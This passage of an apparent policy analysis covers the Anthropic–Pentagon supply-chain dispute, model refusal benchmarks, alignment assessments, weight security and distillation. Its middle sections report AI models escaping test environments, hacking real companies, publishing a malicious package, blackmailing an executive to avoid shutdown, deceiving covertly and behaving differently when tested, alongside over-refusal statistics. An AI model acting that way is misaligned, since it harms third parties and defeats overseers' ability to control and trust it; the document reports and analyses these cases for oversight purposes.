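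Henderson seems to have the stronger argument. Under the majority's definition, nearly every AI lab could be a supply-chain risk, because nearly every lab trains its models to refuse something. The majority can reply that Congress chose the words "any person", and that the Secretary must still find an exclusion necessary before he acts, but that leaves a great deal to the Secretary's judgment. The CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the decision troubling because it creates uncertainty for contractors. The CCIA is a trade association of technology companies that sell to the government, so its members have an obvious interest. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words suggest that lawmakers had other threats in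 mind.

Much of the disagreement between the courts comes from the different statutes they applied. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But both courts also ruled on free speech and due process, where the wording of the two statutes matters much less, and they disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. One reason may be that Judge Lin was also reviewing the President's order and Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, which the two men had announced on social media with insults about the company's politics. The appeals court reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

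On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The full court doesn't seem to have decided by early December, so the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

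### Four ways a vendor might get in the way

Participants in the dispute conflated four claims about what a vendor can do to its customer. The claims differ in their evidence and in how many vendors they apply to.

The evidence on remote access after delivery is clearly on Anthropic's side. Miller and Swift (2026) report in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* that the company also told the appeals court it loses all access once the Pentagon deploys the model. But this depends on who runs the servers. If a headquarters used an ordinary commercial service, including Anthropic's own, the vendor could change the model overnight or close the account. An authorising official should therefore ask every vendor where the weights are and who can replace them.

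Every vendor can influence its model's behaviour through training. A lab decides what its next model will refuse and how it will weigh one value against another, and the customer can't read those decisions in the weights. Judge Lin pointed to the Pentagon's own tests, noting that the government had offered no evidence that they would miss a vulnerability. She was right about the evidence before her, but her ruling doesn't show that the tests are good enough. Testers can find a refusal that appears in one request out of twenty, but they will probably miss a behaviour that depends on a secret trigger. At the May hearing, the two judges who later formed the majority raised concerns that also apply to every vendor, so replacing Claude with Gemini or ChatGPT would not resolve them. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as worrying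 that the model is "still unpredictable" and Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box".

Both courts accepted that Claude had refused some requests in use. In the best documented case, in 2025, it refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The agency was using Anthropic's commercial model, and ordinary questions about dangerous diseases can look like a bioterrorist's. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC was unhappy with the result. A commander could fairly object that a unit in combat can't wait for a fix as a health agency can. But the case is a better argument for buying a suitable version of the model than for banning the company. Other labs also train their models to refuse some requests, so they could have the same problem.

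Anthropic's two prohibitions were only contract terms. The company couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them. If an officer had broken the terms, the contract would not have stopped Claude from complying, although Claude's training might have led it to refuse. Anthropic could have complained, sued or declined to supply the next version. Only these terms set Anthropic apart from the other vendors, at least as Hegseth described those vendors.

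An "any lawful use" provision deals only with this last claim. A vendor can sign one and still deliver a model that refuses lawful requests, because nobody has tested it on the requests soldiers make. The parties may also put limits in the software rather than the contract. On the day of the ban, Amodei wrote to his staff about a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had allegedly agreed on, and dismissed it as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor, and the judge did not decide whether he was right. But if such a layer can block requests, it is more likely to interrupt an operation than a sentence in Anthropic's contract was.

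### How often models refuse

Judges and officials argued about refusals mostly through anecdotes, although researchers have measured them. In June 2025 Knight and colleagues at Scale AI, which also works for the Pentagon, published FORTRESS, a benchmark that scores models both for helping too much and for refusing too much.

Experts wrote 500 prompts to elicit dangerous help in three areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and crime. AI graders judge how much harmful help an answer contains by using four to seven yes-or-no questions written for each prompt. The average gives a risk score from 0 to 100. Each prompt also has a harmless counterpart on a similar subject, and the over-refusal score is the percentage of these that the model refuses.

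| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| OpenAI o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 |

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest risk score, 78.1, and refused almost none of the harmless prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more than one in five of them, so a Pentagon user had some reason to be frustrated with it.

The most encouraging results are for o1, which refused about a quarter as many harmless requests as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, with a risk score only about eight points higher. A lab can therefore make a model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, not just stricter or more lenient. All these models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about the models the Pentagon can buy today.

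FORTRESS also has a limitation for military buyers, because its harmless prompts are ones that a member of the public might reasonably ask. A question about how to bring down a bridge is dangerous from a stranger but routine from an army engineer. A benchmark designed for public safety can count a refusal of that question as a success even though the engineer needed an answer, so a single score can't be right for both the public and the military.

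FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds models for the armed forces, published a test in 2026 of how language models respond to military questions. Veterans of the US Army and special forces wrote the main set of questions, which the researchers tried on 31 public models and three military ones. They counted outright refusals separately from deflections, in which a model responds but avoids the question. Outright refusal rates were as high as 98.2%, and deflection rates ranged from zero to 21.3%.

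EdgeRunner sells an alternative to the public models, so it benefits if they look bad, and the worst model's score is weak evidence about a typical model. Counting deflections separately is still a good idea, because a planner can easily mistake an evasive answer for a complete one. In the port survey, the planner would go back to the original document after a refusal but might not after a deflection.

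Refusals are at least much easier to test for than backdoors, since they need no secret trigger and are usually explicit. The headquarters could write 300 realistic questions about piers, cranes and loads before it signs a contract. If the model answered all 300, the testers could be 95% confident that it refuses fewer than 1% of such questions (0.99^300 is about 0.05). They would have to repeat the test for each new version. An authorising official could then treat refusals like any other known weakness, with a measured rate and a plan for staff to follow when one occurs.

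### Government versions and several vendors

Labs already make versions of their models for government. The Pentagon has used one of these, Anthropic's Claude Gov, since March 2025. In Anthropic's commercial product, separate safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. This removes one way a vendor could interrupt an operation, but the model's training and the contract remain as limits.

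Such versions shift some of the protection from the model to the people around it. If a model answers more questions about explosives, the armed forces have to rely more on vetting, access controls and their own monitoring to stop a disloyal employee or someone with a stolen password. That is a reasonable exchange for an organisation that already vets its staff and guards actual explosives, but it would be a poor one for a product that anyone can sign up for.

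Most of the test results that labs publish are for the products they sell to the public. A government version with different training may refuse fewer requests, but it may also respond differently to an instruction hidden in a document, so the buyer can't assume that the published results apply to it.

The other remedy is to buy from several companies. In June 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with OpenAI, and in July it signed agreements of the same size with Anthropic, Google and xAI. By May 2026 it had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. If one raises its prices, goes bankrupt or objects to an operation, the Pentagon can turn to another.

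Replacing a vendor's model can be slow. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in March, it gave its offices up to 180 days to remove the company's products. As Clearinghouse recounts, Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon was treating those products as a security risk and forbidding other contractors to use them, yet requiring Anthropic to keep supplying them for up to six months. The Pentagon could answer that removing a tool from working systems overnight is also dangerous. The long deadline still suggests that Claude had become hard to replace. During the replacement, a vendor that stopped cooperating would cause more trouble than one that helped, as Anthropic had offered to do.

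Adding vendors reduces refusals less than one might expect, because labs train their models to refuse many of the same things. If two models each refused 2% of requests independently, sending every request the first refused to the second would leave 0.04% unanswered. If half of each model's refusals concern subjects that both refuse, at least 1% of requests remain unanswered, and these are likely to be the weapons-related requests that a military user most needs answered.

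A second vendor is also useful only if the headquarters can switch quickly. That means writing prompts for both models, testing both on the same surveys and getting the authorising official to accept both in advance. The headquarters would also have to defend the second model against hidden instructions, and the vendor could change it. Keeping a downloaded open-weight model in reserve would avoid some of this. The developer can't withdraw or alter the copy on the headquarters' own servers, although the developer still shaped the model in training. The best open-weight models are less capable than the leading commercial ones, but a reserve only has to be good enough to read port surveys until the main system is working again.

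## Can the model itself be the threat?

A second vendor and a reserve model protect the headquarters if a company withdraws its product, but not if a model does harm that its vendor never intended. A summariser can cause such harm only through what it writes, but an agent with a login can delete files, send emails or attack another computer.

### What an alignment assessment looks for

Before releasing a model, labs test whether it does things its developers and users don't want, even when nobody is attacking it. They call this an alignment assessment, and they mostly look for four kinds of behaviour.

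| Behaviour | What the testers set up | What counts against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | A task that the model can't finish honestly | It reports success |
| Sabotage | Work that the model might have a reason to undermine, such as training its replacement | It quietly does the work badly |
| Acting beyond instructions | A shortcut that nobody authorised, such as a password left in a file | It uses the password |
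| Behaving differently when tested | The same situation with and without signs of a test | It behaves better when the signs are there |

Most of the situations are fictional. One model plays the user and the surroundings in many conversations, another grades the transcripts, and researchers read the worst ones. They also read the tested model's written reasoning and, to a limited extent, measure its internal activity.

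Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which the model went beyond its instructions. A simulated user gave an early version of the model a sealed test computer and told it to escape and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model found a way onto the internet and emailed the researcher, as instructed. It then posted details of its method, without being asked, on several obscure but public websites.

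The same card gives a figure for the last row of the table. Anthropic estimated from the model's internal activity that, in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests, the model was considering whether it was being tested. Those transcripts are weaker evidence of how the model behaves outside tests, though it didn't necessarily behave better in them.

In September 2025 OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research measured how often models take covert actions, in which a model deliberately hides or distorts something its user would want to know. OpenAI's o3 did this in 13% of runs. Training o3 to reason about rules against deception before acting reduced the rate to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this suspicion by itself makes covert actions rarer. They couldn't tell how much of the improvement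 would last outside a test.

### Three real companies in a fictional exercise

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviews 141,006 of the company's own test runs and reports that in six of them Claude models reached the internet and gained access to the systems of three outside organisations.

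All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. According to the prompt, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring used with the public product.

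In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. It couldn't reach the fictional company, so it attacked the real one, took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run it eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning, but this never led it to stop. In two of the runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

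Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that told employees of its fictional target to install a Python package that didn't exist, so it set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Opening a PyPI account required an email address, and Mythos 5 thought it needed a phone number to get one. It tried several ways of getting money to buy a number, failed, and then found a free email provider that didn't require one. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Mythos 5 took that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

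Early in the run, the model noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It later dropped this objection because it decided that its environment was staged. It didn't recognise the certificate authorities for its encrypted connections, although they were genuine, and it took the machines' date, 2026, as proof that the environment was fake.

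The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application with basic techniques. It then noticed that the machine was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This figure doesn't show how likely Claude is to attack a third party when it can't reach its intended target, because a model that could reach its target had little reason to look elsewhere, and Anthropic doesn't say in how many runs the target was out of reach. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions, so a victim count based on complaints would have been zero.

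### Did the models escape?

Anthropic calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to tools and a test. Anthropic found no sign that a model pursued its own goal or deliberately tried to leave the test environment. By its account, people left a way out of that environment and gave the models false information about where the models were running.

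Some of the general press described the incidents differently. In *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, Nolan (2026) wrote that the models "broke out" of an environment that was supposed to be isolated. PBS, in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), reported the news alongside OpenAI's "rogue models".

The defence press used both versions. The summary above *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (Kelley, 2026) says the models were "inadvertently given access to the internet", which blames the people who ran the tests. It adds that each model took a different approach to the hacking. Five days later, Defense One ran *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026), about secret safety measures that the government and the companies were preparing. "Break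 free" is fair for OpenAI's models, which defeated their isolation, but Kelley's summary is more accurate for Claude.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling the incidents operational, because a company can fix a network setting quickly. Details in its own account partly contradict that description. The open connection explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company, but not why it carried on after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic concedes that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went "fall short of ideal behavior", whatever the model believed, and plans more training on this. The newest of the three models behaved best, which is encouraging, but Anthropic warns that three accidents aren't a controlled comparison. When it published its account, it was still discussing a review with METR, an independent testing organisation, which would have access to all the transcripts.

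### Where defence documents would put it

Suppose an agent at the headquarters did something similar and attacked a port authority's website because the survey it wanted wasn't in the folder. The Department of Defense's tailoring guide covers threats from outside attackers and compromised suppliers, and this agent is neither. The guide's general controls would still help, since least privilege would have kept the agent off the internet and monitoring might have caught it.

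In NSPM-11, the White House asks for systems that people can steer and correct, but the agent in the July attack showed little of either quality. The memorandum's definition of "AI incident response" doesn't fit the attack well. It covers "performance degradation or data loss or spillage of AI systems", but the agent's performance hadn't degraded, since it found what it was looking for, and the leaked data belonged to somebody else. An incident team could reasonably doubt that the attack was its responsibility. The guidance that the NSA and other agencies published in October fits much better, because it covers agents that do something significant their users didn't intend.

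Since 2012, the Pentagon has used the term "unintended engagements" for a similar problem, in which a weapon uses force against people or objects that its commanders or operators did not intend to target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is meant to prevent these engagements. A weapon may fire at the wrong truck because of an enemy decoy, a coding error, a tampered component or a situation nobody foresaw, and the directive counts all of these as causes of failure. Because the definition depends on the result, officials don't have to decide whether the machine had aims of its own.

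Several of the directive's rules would have been useful to Anthropic and Irregular. An autonomous weapon must complete its engagement within a time and area that match its commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must break off or ask its operator. The Claude models had an objective but no limits on where to look for it, and Anthropic now thinks that a prompt with clear boundaries would probably have kept them off the internet. Weapons testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". With some exceptions, mainly for defensive systems, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development, and three must approve it again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this if there is an urgent military need.

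The directive allows some risk, stating that minimising failure doesn't mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target. A lab can make a model safer by having it stop whenever it is unsure, but a missile defence system that did this would let missiles through.

None of this applies to the agent at the headquarters. The directive excludes unarmed systems and autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so even a model that the Pentagon built to attack networks would fall outside it. In 2023 Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, said that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). That position is harder to defend now that a model can choose 9,000 targets by itself, though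 it was reasonable when a cyber weapon was a program that did what its programmers wrote.

The White House ordered an update of the directive by 3 September 2026 and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* urged the department to tighten the directive's definitions and keep the rest. As of early December, the 2023 text seems to be the latest public version.

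*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring some models under the directive, though probably not one that reads port surveys. Senator Ruben Gallego, by contrast, worries that a hurried rewrite could weaken the existing rules. In a letter to Secretary Hegseth a week after the order, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the danger to American troops and their allies if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

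### The comparison with a human insider

An agent with a login has the access that makes a human insider dangerous. In June 2025, Anthropic researchers applied the term "insider threat" to models and tested 16 of them, from several companies, in fictional offices. In one scenario, a model handled a company's email, including messages showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. All of these models are now old, and the researchers had built the scenario so that blackmail was the obvious way to avoid being shut down.

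The official American definition of an insider threat covers unwitting harm, so it includes an employee who wrecks a live network, believing it to be a training range. The July breaches therefore resemble a known security problem more closely than the word "rogue" suggests.

Several precautions against people also work on models. Least privilege, for example, works just as well on an agent because it doesn't depend on the agent's intentions. If the summariser can read only one folder and can't send anything, it matters little whether a bad action would come from malice, confusion or an instruction hidden in white text.

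Logging carries over too, and may work better on a model than on an embezzler, because a model often writes out its reasoning. But someone has to read the logs, and the agent must not be able to edit them. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and Anthropic didn't find it until July, after another company's announcement prompted it to look.

Separation of duties needs more care. Organisations have one person draft a payment and another approve it because they assume two people are unlikely to be corrupt in the same way. If one clerk in 100 would approve a fraudulent order, two clerks acting independently would both approve it only once in 10,000 times. But two copies of the same model may both approve it nearly once in 100 times if they share the weakness that makes one of them do so. A headquarters that has one copy plan a convoy route and another check it therefore gains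 much less protection than it would from two people working independently. The check should come from a person, or at least from a different model.

Vetting a model is very different from vetting a person. Investigators ask about an applicant's debts, foreign contacts and past conduct because these indicate who might be bribed, blackmailed or recruited. A model has no debts, and the nearest thing to its past is its training data, which the buyer rarely sees. But the buyer can put the same model through 10,000 trial days before deploying it, which no personnel office can do with an applicant. This advantage is smaller if the model can distinguish a trial from ordinary use.

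Motive and deterrence are also of little use with a model. In 2024 an American court sentenced Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who had posted classified documents online, to 15 years in prison. That sentence may deter other people with clearances. The headquarters can repair the problem by deleting a model or sending it back for retraining, but nobody has shown that the prospect of either would restrain another model. The 2025 experiment suggests that a threat of replacement might do the opposite.

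A unit that finds a disloyal clerk can remove that clerk while the others keep working, but if it finds that its AI agent attacks outside websites, every copy in every headquarters has the same tendency. The Pentagon can correct them all with one new version, which is far easier than retraining thousands of people, but it may have to switch them all off until that version is ready.

### A Senate bill that covers both kinds of insider

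In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, put forward the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the bill covers companies whose AI agreements with the Pentagon are worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. The bill would give the defense secretary 180 days to write the regulations.

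The companies would have to tell the Pentagon how they protect their model weights and who has access to them. They would report unauthorised access, theft and sabotage, as well as cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took "unprompted autonomous actions". Each company would certify at least every 90 days that its information was still accurate and complete.

| | National security incidents, such as theft of weights | Material vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour by a model |
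|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 72 hours | 7 days |
| The clock starts when | The company discovers the incident | The company discovers that the problem is material |

The sponsors seem to have had different insiders in mind. Banks told Vincent that adversaries were working to steal American technology and that the Pentagon needed to be able to stop insider threats. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, he is particularly concerned about Chinese nationals on the labs' staff. Gillibrand spoke of powerful technology going into use without "commonsense guardrails". The same list therefore includes both a spy who copies the weights and a model that attacks a stranger's server. This is unusual for a defence document but probably sensible, since the first evidence of either may be an odd entry in the same log.

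Anthropic could have met either deadline for the July breaches, since it identified all three incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Neither deadline would have revealed the April incident sooner, because both run from discovery and a company that doesn't search its logs won't discover an incident. The word "material" also gives a company some room to exclude an embarrassing incident. The bill might not have applied to Anthropic at all, because it covers the Pentagon's large contractors and the Pentagon had excluded the company in March.

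The bill doesn't seem to have passed either chamber by early December 2026, but its ideas could still become law in several ways. In June, Gillibrand had already introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), which went to the Armed Services Committee. It too would require reports within 72 hours or seven days, and it had no cosponsors, according to PolicyRisk's *S4656*. Banks has also worked on reporting rules in the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress nearly always passes. A milder June amendment to a House bill, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would have the secretary issue voluntary guidance to AI contractors on espionage and other risks from their staff.

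### Do the tests say anything about systems in use?

Some of the best-known sceptics work at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In July 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues there published *Lessons from a Chimp*, which compares research on scheming models to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers wanted to find language, relied on striking anecdotes and read too much into what the apes did. Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in AI studies that lack a proper control condition, push a model towards bad behaviour and then describe the result in terms of what the model "wanted".

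An authorising official could also object, more practically, that the 96% rate from the blackmail test gives no usable estimate for the summariser, and that it would be a mistake to enter it in a risk assessment. The email agent in that test was threatened with shutdown, had a compromising secret and had one afternoon to act, while the summariser has a folder of port surveys.

The usual reply is that tests may make models look better than they are. The Anthropic researchers had Opus 4 first consider whether its situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, but it suggests clean results deserve as much suspicion as alarming ones. The July breaches counter another part of the objection, because the companies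 were real and nobody had scripted the damage.

The breaches were still test behaviour in most respects. Anthropic had told the models to attack something and had switched off safeguards that it says would have blocked the attacks in the public product. The breaches are weak evidence that a model reading surveys would start hacking, but better evidence about permissions, since an agent that can't find what it needs may look in places nobody thought to forbid.

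A model's belief that it is being tested can make it behave better or worse. In the blackmail experiment, models that believed they were in a test mostly behaved better. In July the same belief made Mythos 5 more dangerous, because it thought that nobody could get hurt. Armed forces run exercises all the time, often on the networks they would use in a war, so their agents will regularly have good reason to wonder whether a situation is real. An enemy could also mislead an agent by hiding a line of white text in a document, saying that everything in the folder is part of an exercise.

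## Who must be kept from the strongest models?

An enemy may hide a line of text in the headquarters' files to mislead the model that summarises them. Another may want an equally good model for its own staff. It can steal the weights, train its own model on a better model's answers, or open an account under a false name. The headquarters probably wouldn't notice, because its own model would still summarise port surveys as well as before. The harm comes later, when somebody uses the stolen weights, the trained model or the account.

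### Five levels of protection for the weights

Security specialists usually discuss theft of weights using a scale from RAND (2024), a research organisation with long-standing ties to the US armed forces. *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts, including six national security officials and 14 senior staff from frontier labs. It lists 38 kinds of attack, from password guessing to an armed break-in, and estimates which attackers could carry out each.

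They concentrated on the weights because a thief who copies them avoids most of the expense of making a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but a thief would have had to pay only for the computing power to run it, an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One of its requirements | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
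| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, not on staff laptops | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave | 4 |
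| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for models in production | 8 |

Some of the requirements come from government rules. At SL3, a lab must meet the standard that defence contractors follow for controlled unclassified information, the category that includes the port surveys. At SL5, it needs protection equivalent to what Top Secret intelligence gets.

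The limit on outgoing data at SL4 works because the weights are a huge file and answers are short. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets one megabyte leave per second (both figures are invented). That is enough for about 250,000 tokens of answers per second, but a thief who used the whole connection would need 23 days to copy the weights. One who used a tenth of it to avoid attention would need more than seven months. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful, while others thought it would fail and obstruct legitimate work.

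No frontier lab seems to publish its level on this scale. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights on FAR.AI's website, the speaker says such information is "not publicly stated anywhere". Anthropic came fairly close in May 2025, when it said its new protections were aimed at criminal groups and most insiders, but not at sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. That would be roughly SL3 without the protection against sophisticated insiders. Labs have a good reason to be vague, since admitting to SL2 would invite attacks, but outsiders then can't check whether a lab's security has kept up with its models.

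In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. A first version of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026. Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national programme to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo also warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. The table would then understate the threat from such attackers, because a criminal gang with a strong model might attack like a state agency. The British institute's test, in which Astra broke into a network for a few hundred dollars, suggests that this is already starting.

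Even perfect protection of a model's weights would leave other secrets exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach used for weights to the methods behind a model, some of which an engineer could reveal in a brief conversation.

The White House doesn't want any vendor to be able to switch off a model that troops depend on, and the surest way to prevent that is to run a copy on government servers. But RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the weaknesses it identifies. Each copy on a classified network gives spies another target, on a network the lab can't inspect.

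### Copying a model through its answers

Locks on the data centre do little to prevent distillation, because the copier uses the model as a customer does.

Copying works best when the copier can see the probabilities behind each answer. If the stronger model (the teacher) gives each possible next token *t* a probability *p*(*t*), and the copier's model (the student) gives it *q*(*t*), training adjusts the student to reduce

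*L* = −Σ *p*(*t*) log *q*(*t*)

Suppose the teacher model gives "pier" a probability of 60%, "quay" 30% and "dock" 10%. From this one example, the student model learns that all three words fit and how well each does. A customer who sees only the finished text gets one of those words, so the student needs many more examples to learn the same thing. Labs can therefore slow copying by hiding the probabilities, but they still have to show customers the text.

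In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. RAND's SL3 includes a limit on the volume of queries from one set of credentials, but someone copying a model through thousands of accounts can keep each account below it.

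On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the Chinese government was probably aware. The agencies also listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports.

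CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The numbers only partly support this. If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude produced 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion, about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek said it pre-trained V3. That is far too little to replace pre-training, but it could still be very valuable in the later stages of training, when a lab needs much less data and good examples are expensive.

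China has given two replies that are hard to reconcile. In April, after the White House made a similar accusation, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. But Reuters reported in November that, in July talks, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

Labs themselves distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and in 2024 OpenAI began offering customers a tool for distilling one OpenAI model into another. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use forbid training a competing model on their outputs. Breaking such terms is normally a matter for a civil court, and an American lab would find it hard to enforce a judgment in Beijing. The false accounts are stronger grounds for complaint than the distillation itself, because they show that somebody knew the lab would object.

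The partnerships that the White House ordered against "malicious distillation attacks" were due by 3 October. They may include joint research that companies can't do alone and technical support like that given to defence contractors. NSPM-11 doesn't define "malicious". An American start-up that trained a rival model on Claude's answers would break the same terms as DeepSeek, but the NSA would be unlikely to issue a warning about it. A lab would see both companies as competitors who copied its work, while the White House would treat only DeepSeek as a security threat, because it is Chinese.

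Officials and labs also worry that a copy may lack the original's safeguards. In an April memorandum, the White House science office acknowledged that distilled models don't fully replicate the originals, but warned that copiers can use distillation to strip out security measures, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The office's director, Michael Kratsios, doubted that the copies' abilities would last as labs got better at detecting distillation (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). He may be right about companies that need a constant supply of answers from the original models, but a model already trained on such answers keeps the abilities it gained.

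### Mythos and the order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model could find and exploit security flaws unusually quickly. Through Project Glasswing, it gave more than 40 selected organisations early access so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. CISA was not among them, even though it helps to protect banks and power plants (AlterNet's *Top government cybersecurity agency 'left behind' with no access to key software*). Around the start of June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in water and healthcare (Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026)).

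The Pentagon's Emil Michael called such models "cyber weapons" on 4 June and said their makers must be "careful and thoughtful" (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). In March he had objected to Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon, but he now wanted the company to be careful about other users. The two positions are compatible if the state decides who may use a weapon. But "weapon" is an odd term for these models, because they also find software flaws so that the software's owners can repair them.

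Two days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on such models, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order has four main steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well a model can attack computers.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
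4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

All of this is voluntary, and the President ruled out using the section to create a licensing scheme. A May draft gave the government up to 90 days of access, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm. The 30-day period ends when other trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, though news reports often describe it as a review before public release.

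The order is also narrower than the labs' own frameworks. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen would be covered only if it was also good at hacking.

The voluntary approach lasted ten days before the government restricted two Anthropic models. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of its new Mythos 5 model, to the public. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed both under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic complied by disabling the models for all its customers. Officials feared that military or intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain them, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), which cites Reuters.

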